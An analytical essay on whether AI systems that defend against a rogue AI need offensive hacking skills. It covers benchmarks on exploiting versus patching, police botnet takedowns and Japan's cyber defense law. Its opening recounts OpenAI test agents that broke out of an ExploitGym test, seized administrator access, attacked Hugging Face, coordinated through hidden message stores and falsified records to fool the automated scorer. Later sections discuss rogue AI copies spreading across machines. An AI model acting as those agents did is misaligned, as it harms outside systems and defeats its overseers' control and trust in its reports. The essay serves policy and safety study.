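The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face ended it. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the central coordinators it had identified, stopped running around the start of July 12, but it could not find out why. The remaining agents had learned little about fooling the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Whatever stopped the others therefore helped end the attack, and as far as anyone knows, it was not a defensive measure.

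On July 19, agents at OpenAI based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI noticed unusual activity that day and began stopping the tests. Its staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for their messages.

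On July 17, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach, and had found one of OpenAI's server addresses in its investigation. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing what they had found, and neither had to break into the other's systems.

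By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. So even a developer with full authority over its own computers took more than a week to find everything it wanted to switch off.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. On June 27 its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5 they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the vulnerable parts. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the Internet again by another route. The repair had closed some vulnerabilities, but the agents were still free to look for more. Ending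 the tests would have stopped them. OpenAI had all the access it needed, but the people in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

Having this kind of off switch makes the case a much easier test than the one Vermeer imagines. Only two models appear to have been involved, and one of them powered about 95 percent of the agents. Both belonged to a company that wanted to stop the attack once it knew about it. The agents also weren't trying to survive. METR describes agents volunteering for experiments that risked ruining their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not the people who might shut them down.

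If the AI had hidden working copies of itself on other people's computers, Hugging Face could still have rebuilt its servers and revoked its credentials, but OpenAI could not have ended the threat by shutting down its own machines. The operator might also have been unwilling to help. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thinks the result would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face would still have controlled its own systems, but it might have had nobody to call who could switch the agents off.

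## Is finding flaws to fix them the same skill as finding flaws to exploit them?

Hugging Face's engineers could find the flaw in their software because the agents had already used it. To fix such a flaw before a rogue AI finds it, a defender has to search for it in much the same way as an attacker would. Both search the code for a possible flaw, check that it is real and work out how much harm it could do. Their work differs after that, when the attacker writes an exploit and the defender writes a patch.

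The two skills overlap less than this suggests. A defender doesn't always have to take the middle steps as far as an attacker does, and an AI model that is good at patching may be bad at writing exploits, or the reverse.

### Why proving a flaw often means triggering it

A suspicious piece of code may be harmless, for example because another part of the program blocks dangerous input before it gets there. The most reliable way to find out is usually to run the program and try to make it fail. This check matters more when AI models search for flaws, because they sometimes report ones that don't exist, and somebody has to spend time ruling those out.

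How much the check resembles an attack depends on the flaw. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Testing tools can catch these errors when they occur, so a tester only has to trigger the error once and doesn't have to exploit it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their company, Anthropic, and that all 112 proved real.

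Taking control of a computer through a memory error is a separate and usually harder job. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that could crash the program, but the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit further. Sometimes an attacker only wants a crash, though, and the same model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let a stranger crash affected machines over a network.

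Proving that a logic flaw exists can mean carrying out the attack. The program runs as written, but its code allows something its designers never intended. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another customer's project because the program never checked whose project it was. An AI agent proved this by logging in as one user and deleting a project that belonged to another. An attacker would take the same steps, but the agent used test accounts on the researchers' own copy of the software.

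### Judging how serious a flaw is

Defenders who find many flaws have to decide which to fix first. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had found thousands of vulnerabilities they believed were serious, but the software's maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the team's findings.

Writing an exploit is a good way to learn how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that looked harmless in the code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Writing an exploit revealed that the protection didn't cover that part of the program and that anyone on the Internet could take complete control of an affected server.

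Many flaws never let an attacker run code of their choosing. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research organization Epoch AI, includes an estimate from the makers of ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. By that estimate, only 60 to 70 percent of the benchmark's vulnerabilities give an attacker this ability, even with standard protections switched off. A defender can patch the others too, so some patching has no counterpart in attack.

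A defender can also estimate severity without proof. Expert reviewers gave the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89 percent of the 198 reports they checked, according to Carlini and colleagues. But an estimate based on reading the code can be wrong, as the FreeBSD flaw shows, and in that case the error would have left a serious hole open.

### The same models on both sides

Several experiments have scored AI models on both patching and exploiting. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues took 25 real software systems containing 40 vulnerabilities, for which organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks. In the Detect task, an agent had to find a vulnerability without being told what it was. In the other two, the agent received a description of the vulnerability. It then had to write a working exploit in the Exploit task, or repair the code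 without breaking the functions the researchers tested in the Patch task. Each agent had up to three attempts.

Eight agents took part. The table compares two models. The researchers ran each model once with a commercial coding tool and once with a plain command line.

| Model | Tools | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Coding tool | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | Command line | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
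| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Coding tool | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) | Command line | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Both models look much better at defense when they use a coding tool. The tool raised o3's patching score by 55 percentage points but its exploiting score by only 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but not necessarily with exploits. Guardrails may also have widened the gap, since o3 refused 14.1 percent of the time with the coding tool and 0.37 percent without it.

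Among the five models that used the plain command line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at both exploiting and patching, while o3 scored lowest at patching and tied for lowest at exploiting. Five models are too few to prove much, but we would expect these results if both tasks draw on a common ability.

The low Detect scores don't show how many flaws the agents could have found and then fixed. An agent generally passed only if it supplied an exploit that worked on the flawed software and failed on a repaired version, so an agent that correctly described a flaw but couldn't exploit it scored nothing.

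In a 2026 benchmark, a leading AI model was better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. OpenAI built the benchmark, EVMbench, with the investment firm Paradigm. It tests AI on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 vulnerabilities, though other accounts say 120. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72 percent of the vulnerabilities it faced but fixed only 41.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection score, 45.6 percent.

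These percentages are not directly comparable, because the patching and exploiting tests used fewer tasks than the detection test, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes. The tests also define success differently. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that an exploit succeeds if it changes something on the blockchain, such as by moving money from one account to another. For detection, an agent writes a report, and another model compares it with a list of known flaws. An agent can therefore get credit for finding a flaw without exploiting it, unlike in BountyBench.

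The agents probably did better at attack partly because success is easier to check. An agent trying to steal money can see whether the balance has changed and try again if it hasn't. An agent looking for every flaw in a program can't tell when it has finished, and TechInformed reports that some stopped after finding one. EVMbench concluded that the main obstacle was finding flaws, more than repairing or exploiting them. If so, attackers and defenders share the hardest part of the work.

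The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found that EVMbench's list of known flaws included at least four vulnerabilities rated as highly severe that nobody could exploit in practice. Unlike the FreeBSD flaw, which was worse than it looked, these were less serious than their ratings, so a defender relying on the ratings would have fixed them before flaws that mattered more.

Another experiment put the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, on both sides of 23 hacking contests in which each team protected its own system while trying to break into the other's. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the agents patched vulnerabilities 54.3 percent of the time and gained entry 28.3 percent of the time. Defense lost this apparent advantage under stricter rules that required defenders to keep their services running and prevent attacks completely. Keeping services running matters because a patch that protects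 a hospital's booking system by taking it offline also stops staff from using it.

Patching scores have since risen a great deal. In *PatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks in an older patching test, SEC-bench, on a budget of at most $5 per task. But the paper warns that the model may have memorized the original developers' public repairs. A patch can also pass by suppressing the one crash the test looks for without fixing the underlying flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) similarly notes that a repair may stop the original exploit but fail against a later attack.

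Patches are harder to verify than exploits, because a single break-in proves that an exploit works, while a patch that stops one attack may still fail against another. A 90 percent score for patching is therefore less impressive than it looks beside a score for exploiting. Checking a patch means looking for other ways around it, which takes some of the attacker's skill.

### What changed with Claude Mythos Preview

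In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations so they could secure important software first. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits. The ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at patching.

Only a month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. When researchers gave Opus 4.6 flaws it had found in Firefox, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment and gained partial control in another 29 cases. The attempts targeted a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual protections, so they don't show that either model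 could take over an ordinary user's computer.

Opus 4.6 scored 74 percent, according to Epoch AI, on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model receives a description of a known vulnerability and has to make the program crash. CyberGym and the Firefox experiment use different software, but together they suggest that a model can be good at triggering flaws and still be almost unable to use them to take control of a machine.

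So a model can have one ability without the other, at least for a while. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was useful for defense but poor at attack. Most of that difference disappeared with the next model, though no one had set out to remove it. Carlini and colleagues are describing their own company's training, and outsiders can't check how much related material it included. But their explanation fits the general pattern, because writing an exploit requires the same careful reasoning about code that developers want for ordinary programming.

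Even Mythos Preview found some flaws it couldn't exploit. It discovered several in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of protection prevented it from exploiting any of them remotely. It did combine other flaws to let a user with limited access to a Linux machine gain full control.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The 90 percent confidence interval was wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even 3 months would be a clear advance.

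Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had searched as hard with them.

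Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest a smaller advance. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability, and the model's other four reports were false alarms. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so these results don't show what the model would find in ordinary software.

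Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview helped people searching for flaws mainly by reducing false alarms and judging severity better. It attributes the drop in false alarms partly to the model's ability to write exploits, because a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose which ones to fix. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from offensive skill, though the companies were using the model on software they were responsible for.

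There is much less public evidence on whether patching improved at the same rate. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's collection focused explicitly on defense, and it tested writing rules to detect attacks, not repairing software.

### Offensive skill by December 2026

Besides finding flaws in individual programs, an intruder attacking a company's network has to look for passwords, work out how the computers connect and move between them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on this with simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and weakly defended network.

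By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The new network had stronger security, and AISI had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building it with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

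GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier network tests.

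AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Nobody was actively defending the network. A real defender might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off, as Hugging Face eventually did. Still, security specialists had designed the network to keep intruders out, and the models repeatedly found ways in that its builders had missed.

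The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate on challenges rated "hard", compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

Neither test scored the models on fixing the flaws they found, so the network test can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is as good at closing the paths it discovered as it was at finding them.

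### How a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes

A patch protects the computers that install it, but it can also help people attack those still running the old version, because anyone can compare the two versions and see what changed. The fix for the Lunary flaw, for example, added a check that a project belongs to the user's organization before the user can delete it. Anyone who sees the new check can infer that the old version lacked it.

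Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and tested how well Mythos Preview could use one to write an exploit. They gave it a list of 100 memory flaws in Linux reported in 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable. For each, it tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and it succeeded with more than half.

For the exploits the researchers describe in detail, the model started with only the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One exploit took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. The researchers say this work used to take a skilled person days to weeks per flaw.

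The experiment used old flaws, and Mythos Preview may have learned about some of them in training. In a few cases it referred to exploits that other people had published. But the researchers say the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the results. Another limitation is that the exploits described in detail depended on a setting that most well-protected machines disable.

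The faster attackers can write an exploit, the more machines are still unpatched when it is ready. Suppose that 1,000 machines need a patch and that half of those still without it install it each week. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 2^(−*t*/7). If attackers need 14 days to write an exploit, 250 machines are still exposed when it is ready. If they need one day, about 906 are still exposed, more than three times as many, even though the patch is equally good in both cases.

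Defenders are now publishing patches very quickly. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre said that Linux's developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Later in November, the centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The centre did not say that the attackers had learned about these weaknesses from patches, but old weaknesses are dangerous mainly on unpatched computers.

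A defender AI that only writes patches could still help a rogue AI, because the rogue could learn from each published patch what to try on machines that had not installed it. Automatic updates reduce this risk, but only on machines whose owners have agreed to them.

### Where a defender could stop

A defender investigating a memory error can stop once it has triggered the fault on its own copy of the software, which is usually enough to show that the flaw is real and to help find the code that needs repair. Opus 4.6 was useful at this stage, even though it could hardly write exploits.

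With a logic flaw like Lunary's, the defender would have to stop before proving that the flaw can be exploited. A programmer who notices that nothing checks who owns a project can add the check without deleting someone else's project to prove it is needed. But she may have misunderstood the program, and the new check may block people who should have access. That risk may be acceptable for a small change, but skipping the proof is a poor way to repair a system that thousands of other programs rely on.

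A defender that refuses to write exploits is at the greatest disadvantage when it has to judge how severe a flaw is. It would have to rely on estimates of severity or patch every flaw it found. Patching everything will become more realistic as AI makes repairs easier, but people would still have to review and install the patches, and each patch could point attackers to another flaw.

Checking a patch takes some offensive skill too, since somebody has to try to get around it. For some software, mathematical proof can replace part of this work. Otherwise, a defender can run the attacks on an isolated copy or leave them to a separate team. Neither approach requires the defender to use an exploit on someone else's computer.

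A defender can therefore find and fix many flaws without using an attacker's full set of tools, but it may well be able to use them. Knowing about flaws did not make Opus 4.6 good at exploiting them, but Mythos Preview gained that skill as its general abilities improved. An AI capable enough to find flaws before an advanced rogue AI does will probably be able to exploit many of them, so its training or its operators would have to ensure that it only fixes them.

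## Can a defender clean other people's machines without hacking them?

A patch protects a computer against future attacks, but it may not remove malware (hostile software) that is already running. Somebody has to remove it from each infected machine, and the owners often don't know that anything is wrong. Police have therefore removed malware from large numbers of computers without asking the owners. They mostly didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because they could take over a way in that the attackers had already built.

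### Programs that spread to remove others

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between mainframe computers over the ARPANET, the predecessor of the Internet. Ray Tomlinson later wrote a version that copied itself. Another program, Reaper, then moved through the same network to find and delete Creeper. Creeper had no defenses, so Reaper's job was far easier than a hunter/killer AI's would be.

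In August 2003, a self-copying program, or worm, called Blaster was spreading between computers through a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows. Someone released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same vulnerability, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. According to Microsoft, the patch did not always install successfully.

Welchia also caused a lot of disruption. Web services for 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers almost stopped, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* described long lines at Vancouver airport, where Air Canada passengers had to check in manually, and trouble with the Kentucky state computers that handled food stamps and child support. The US State Department quarantined one of its networks and for nine hours could not check visa applicants for criminal histories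 or links to terrorism, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*.

Much of this harm came from Welchia's traffic. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported that the worm sometimes clogged networks so badly that it caused nearly as many problems as Blaster. This unintended effect was close to what Vermeer's digital vermin would be designed to do.

The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch out of caution and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. An owner can have good reasons to leave a machine alone for a while, and an outsider who breaks in to fix it won't know them. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in a message to a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms (Weaver, 2003, *Re*).

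Welchia is strong evidence against releasing a self-copying program that nobody supervises, but weaker evidence against using a defender that tests its method beforehand, contacts only infected machines and can stop when something goes wrong. Governments have since tried something closer to the second approach.

### Using the attackers' own controls

Criminals and spies often control infected computers as a group, called a botnet. The machines usually contact a server for instructions, so anyone who takes over the server and has the right passwords or encryption keys can send their own.

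The FBI used attackers' passwords in 2021, after hackers had broken into many of the Microsoft Exchange servers that organizations use for email. The hackers had left behind web shells, small programs that let them return and issue commands. According to an FBI affidavit attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), agents would enter the password for each shell, copy the shell as evidence and send a command through it that made the server delete the shell. This could work even if the owner had since patched the vulnerability that let the hackers in.

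In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a botnet criminals used to install other malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police replaced the malware on those servers with a file of their own. Infected computers would download the file during an update Emotet's operators had already programmed, and the file would cut the computers off from the criminals. The German federal police also arranged for Emotet to uninstall itself on April 25. They waited three months to collect evidence and identify the affected systems, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

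Qakbot, a similar botnet, required more engineering. Its operators sent their commands through several layers of servers, and the first layer consisted of infected computers belonging to victims. An FBI affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The FBI had obtained the operators' encryption keys, so it could send commands to the first-layer computers.
2. It would tell them to replace part of the Qakbot malware with an FBI version containing a new key, which would lock the operators out.
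3. It would redirect those computers to an FBI server.
4. The other infected machines checked in every one to four minutes. When they did, the FBI server would tell them to download an uninstaller.

The KV botnet consisted of old home and office routers that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, used to disguise where its attacks came from. In the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2023 *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI proposed to find the routers by sending out the botnet's own commands, which only an infected router could answer. The FBI would then order the malware to delete itself, and would change some of the routers' settings to make reinfection harder.

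The operation against PlugX, a tool that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used for spying, was the simplest technically. French police had access to the server that one version of PlugX contacted, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI worked with the French police to send that command to infected computers in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation* puts the total at about 4,258 computers.

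| Operation | Machines affected | What remained | Who authorized it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of web shells deleted | Any unpatched vulnerabilities and other malware | A US judge |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million infected, over 45,000 of them in the US | Other malware that Emotet had installed | Authorities in several countries |
| Qakbot, 2023 | About 700,000 infected, 200,000 of them in the US | Ransomware, password stealers and other malware | A US judge, for computers in the US |
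| KV botnet, 2023–24 | Hundreds of routers | Other malware, on routers that no longer received security updates | A US judge |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers cleaned | Any infected USB drives, which could spread PlugX again | A US judge, in nine successive warrants |

For Emotet and Qakbot, the table gives the number of infected machines the police had identified, some of which may never have received the police file.

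In each case the defenders left something unrepaired, mostly on purpose. Every extra change to a stranger's computer could break something, and the US warrants allowed only the changes that the FBI had described in advance. Removing Qakbot from a hospital's computer could therefore leave behind ransomware that Qakbot had installed. Such restraint would be risky against a rogue AI that had left itself another way back in.

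### Taking over a control channel is not the same as breaking in

To take over an attacker's control channel, a defender has to understand the malware in detail and obtain its keys or server, but doesn't have to find or exploit a vulnerability in the victim's computer. Commands sent through the channel affect only computers running the malware, while an exploit like the one Welchia used works on any vulnerable computer, infected or not.

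This makes a seized control channel less dangerous to keep than a collection of exploits. The FBI could control a machine through Qakbot only while the malware was still on it. Until then, anyone with the same keys and access could have installed ransomware on hundreds of thousands of computers, and Qakbot's operators were charging other criminals for that ability.

Taking over the channel can also require offensive skill. The FBI had gained access to computers that Qakbot's administrators used, but the public version of its affidavit does not explain how. If agents hacked those computers, they still needed an attacker's skills, even though they used them on the criminals' machines rather than the victims'.

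According to an affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI studied Snake, malware used by a hacking group called Turla, on infected computers whose owners had agreed to give the agency physical access. The FBI then developed a way to control Snake remotely and asked a court for permission to disable it on other computers, whose owners had not consented.

An FBI operation in April 2026 was closer to an ordinary break-in. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had exploited known vulnerabilities to steal login credentials for thousands of TP-Link routers. It then changed the settings that determine where a router looks up web addresses, so that selected users could end up at Russian imitations of services such as Microsoft's webmail. The FBI could not undo those changes just by ordering a piece of malware to delete itself.

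Instead, the FBI developed its own commands for the compromised routers, which were in more than 23 states. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* explains that the commands collected evidence, restored the proper settings and blocked the GRU's original way in. According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, the FBI got in by the same remote access method as the GRU, and the owners did not know beforehand. Of the FBI operations described here, this one best supports the claim that defenders need an attacker's tools as well as an attacker's knowledge.

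### What a warrant changes

US law lets a single judge authorize remote searches of malware-damaged computers when the computers are in five or more federal court districts. The rule's drafters had botnets in mind, since infected computers are usually scattered across the country. The warrants for these operations typically ran for 14 days. They barred the FBI from collecting people's messages and other content, and the FBI had to make reasonable efforts to tell owners afterward. The FBI tested its commands on its own equipment first.

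The FBI's operations were therefore very different from Welchia, but that doesn't mean the owners consented. In the KV botnet affidavit, the FBI acknowledged that its changes would interfere with people's control of their own routers, and said it needed a warrant for that reason. It argued that the owners' innocence made no difference, because US courts have long allowed searches of innocent people's property for evidence of someone else's crime.

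The Japanese technology blogger Jxck (2026) makes the same point in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, an explanation of Japan's new cyber defense law. Jxck notes that the Americans were accessing ordinary people's routers, not the hackers' equipment, so others could regard the clean-up as unauthorized access just like the hackers' own. A warrant settles who may send a command, for how long and for what purpose, but it doesn't change the command the router receives.

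A warrant also applies only within the country that issued it. The Qakbot warrant covered only computers in the United States, although the FBI expected infected computers throughout the world to download its file. In its Emotet affidavit, the FBI specified that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the malware on an overseas server. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by SearchSecurity, called sending code through a botnet a "thorny topic" even when the intentions are good. These operations caused little public conflict between governments, perhaps because they removed malware and did nothing else that anyone noticed. Governments might object more if a foreign AI changed the same computers on its own judgment.

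### Japan's standing power to enter attacking servers

Each American operation needed a warrant for a particular piece of malware. Japan has gone further and given its authorities a standing power to act before an attack does damage. Under a law passed in May 2025, police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may take steps such as deleting harmful programs from a suspected attacker's server once they see signs of a serious attack (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to begin active cyber defense operations in October*, 2026). The server may be in another country, and it may also belong to an innocent company whose machine the attackers have taken over.

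According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, the authorities may act only when necessary to prevent or limit a serious incident, and under strict oversight. They generally need prior approval from an independent commission, and must consult the foreign minister before entering a server abroad. If there is no time to get the commission's approval, they can act first and report afterward. Oversight is weakest under this exception, which would probably matter most against a fast-moving AI.

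Jxck points out that Japan's law against unauthorized computer access has not changed. The government has instead specified when certain officials may take actions that might otherwise be crimes. These new powers do not protect a private company that breaks into an attacking server.

The law is only partly in force. The power to enter and neutralize servers took effect on October 1, 2026, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). But the government's new powers to collect and use communications data do not take effect until November 23, 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officials may enter an attacking server but lack one of the law's main tools for finding it. Recorded Future, a security company, expects the biggest practical constraint to be connecting clues from many organizations quickly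 enough to act on them.

A senior member of the Japanese government told TV Asahi that the power meant going on the attack first, and compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* raises questions about oversight, civil liberties and how other countries might react. It is too early to know how the safeguards will work in practice.

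### Routes that leave the owner's computer alone

A defender can sometimes stop malware without changing anything on a victim's machine. If police seize the server that infected computers contact, or the web address that leads to it, they can leave the computers' requests unanswered. The malware stays on the computers but gets no new commands. A hosting company can also hand over a server it has rented to a criminal, so the server's owner has consented even if the criminal has not. Police begin accessing other people's computers without consent when they use the seized server to send commands to them.

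Defenders can also limit how many machines they touch. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* announced that investigators had removed Gootloader, malware that opened the way for ransomware, from more than 100 servers. The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation worked with Internet providers to identify the remaining infected systems, notify the victims and help with repairs. In 2022, the FBI similarly removed malware called Cyclops Blink only from the devices that controlled its botnet. The victims had to fix the underlying vulnerability themselves, according to the department's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*.

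Asking owners to clean their own computers respects their consent but doesn't always work. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a public campaign about the Exchange servers in March 2021, but web shells remained on many of them at the end of the month. The FBI thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the shells, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skills. Restarting a router removed the KV malware and took no skill, but most owners didn't know they had a reason to do it.

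A public warning can also slow an infection without ending it. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the vulnerability that the Kimwolf botnet was using to spread. The disclosure slowed the spread somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany still had to act against Kimwolf and related botnets in March.

Internet providers and hosting companies know which customer is using an address, so they can pass on warnings, and they can often disconnect a machine using equipment they own. During the Emotet operation, the FBI notified more than 20 US hosting providers directly and contacted authorities in more than 50 countries about providers there. Working through providers avoids a break-in, but each one has to read the message, believe it and decide to act. Hugging Face may have recovered the agents' logs this way during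 its "counter-intervention", with help from Modal.

### Would any of this be fast enough?

Clean-ups have usually been slow to start. Microsoft reported the Exchange attacks on March 2, 2021, and the FBI's warrant took effect on about April 9, 38 days later. A rogue AI that doubled daily could have recovered from a single surviving copy well before then. Worms can spread much faster. In 2003, SQL Slammer infected most of its 75,000 victims within ten minutes, using a vulnerability for which a patch had been available for six months.

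Once defenders are ready, though, they can clean machines quickly. The Exchange operation was over by April 13, within days of starting. Computers infected with Qakbot contacted its servers every few minutes, so the FBI could offer an uninstaller to most of those online almost at once. Most of the delay came from investigating the malware, building and testing a tool, and getting permission. Capable AI could shorten the technical work, and courts or legislatures could arrange permission in advance, as Japan has tried to do.

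The PlugX operation was slow even after it began. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* shows that the FBI had to wait for each infected computer to contact the server. The operation cleaned 4,258 computers between August 28, 2024 and January 3, 2025, or about 33 a day. Removing 33 copies of a rogue AI a day would offset the growth of roughly 1,400 copies if their number doubled every 30 days, but of only a few dozen if it doubled daily. A more urgent operation might go faster, but it couldn't reach machines that never contacted the server.

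A rogue AI might also leave defenders no control channel to take over. PlugX deleted itself because its programmers had included a command to do so, and it could not check who sent the command. An AI with a complete copy of itself on each machine would not need orders from a server. It might also recognize a false instruction, or change its keys after losing the first machine.

Botnets without a central server can be hard to stop. Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, passed commands directly between infected computers. Authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it only in 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. They used a peer-to-peer sinkhole, which generally feeds infected machines false addresses so that they contact the defenders instead of each other. They also seized web addresses linked to Sality,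 but left providers and owners to clean the infected machines. A similar method might stop a rogue AI that had split its weights across many machines and needed them to communicate, but not one that could run independently on each machine.

If there is no control channel, and neither the owner nor the provider responds in time, a defender has to break into the machine to clean it. The quickest way to do that on thousands of machines might be a self-spreading program like Welchia. A careful defender could test the program first and limit its traffic, but would still be using an exploit to enter computers without their owners' consent.

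## Is shutting down a rogue AI's computers different from attacking a rival's?

A defender can stop an AI by breaking into the computers it runs on, but cutting their power or disabling their chips also works and may take no hacking. A government that wanted to cripple another country's AI would do the same things. The capabilities needed for a shutdown depend mostly on who owns the computers and whether the owner agrees to it.

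### The operator's own machines

A company can stop its own AI agent by pausing the program, blocking the credentials it uses or switching off the servers. The company already controls the machines, so it needs only the authority to give the order, and its main difficulty is knowing when to give it.

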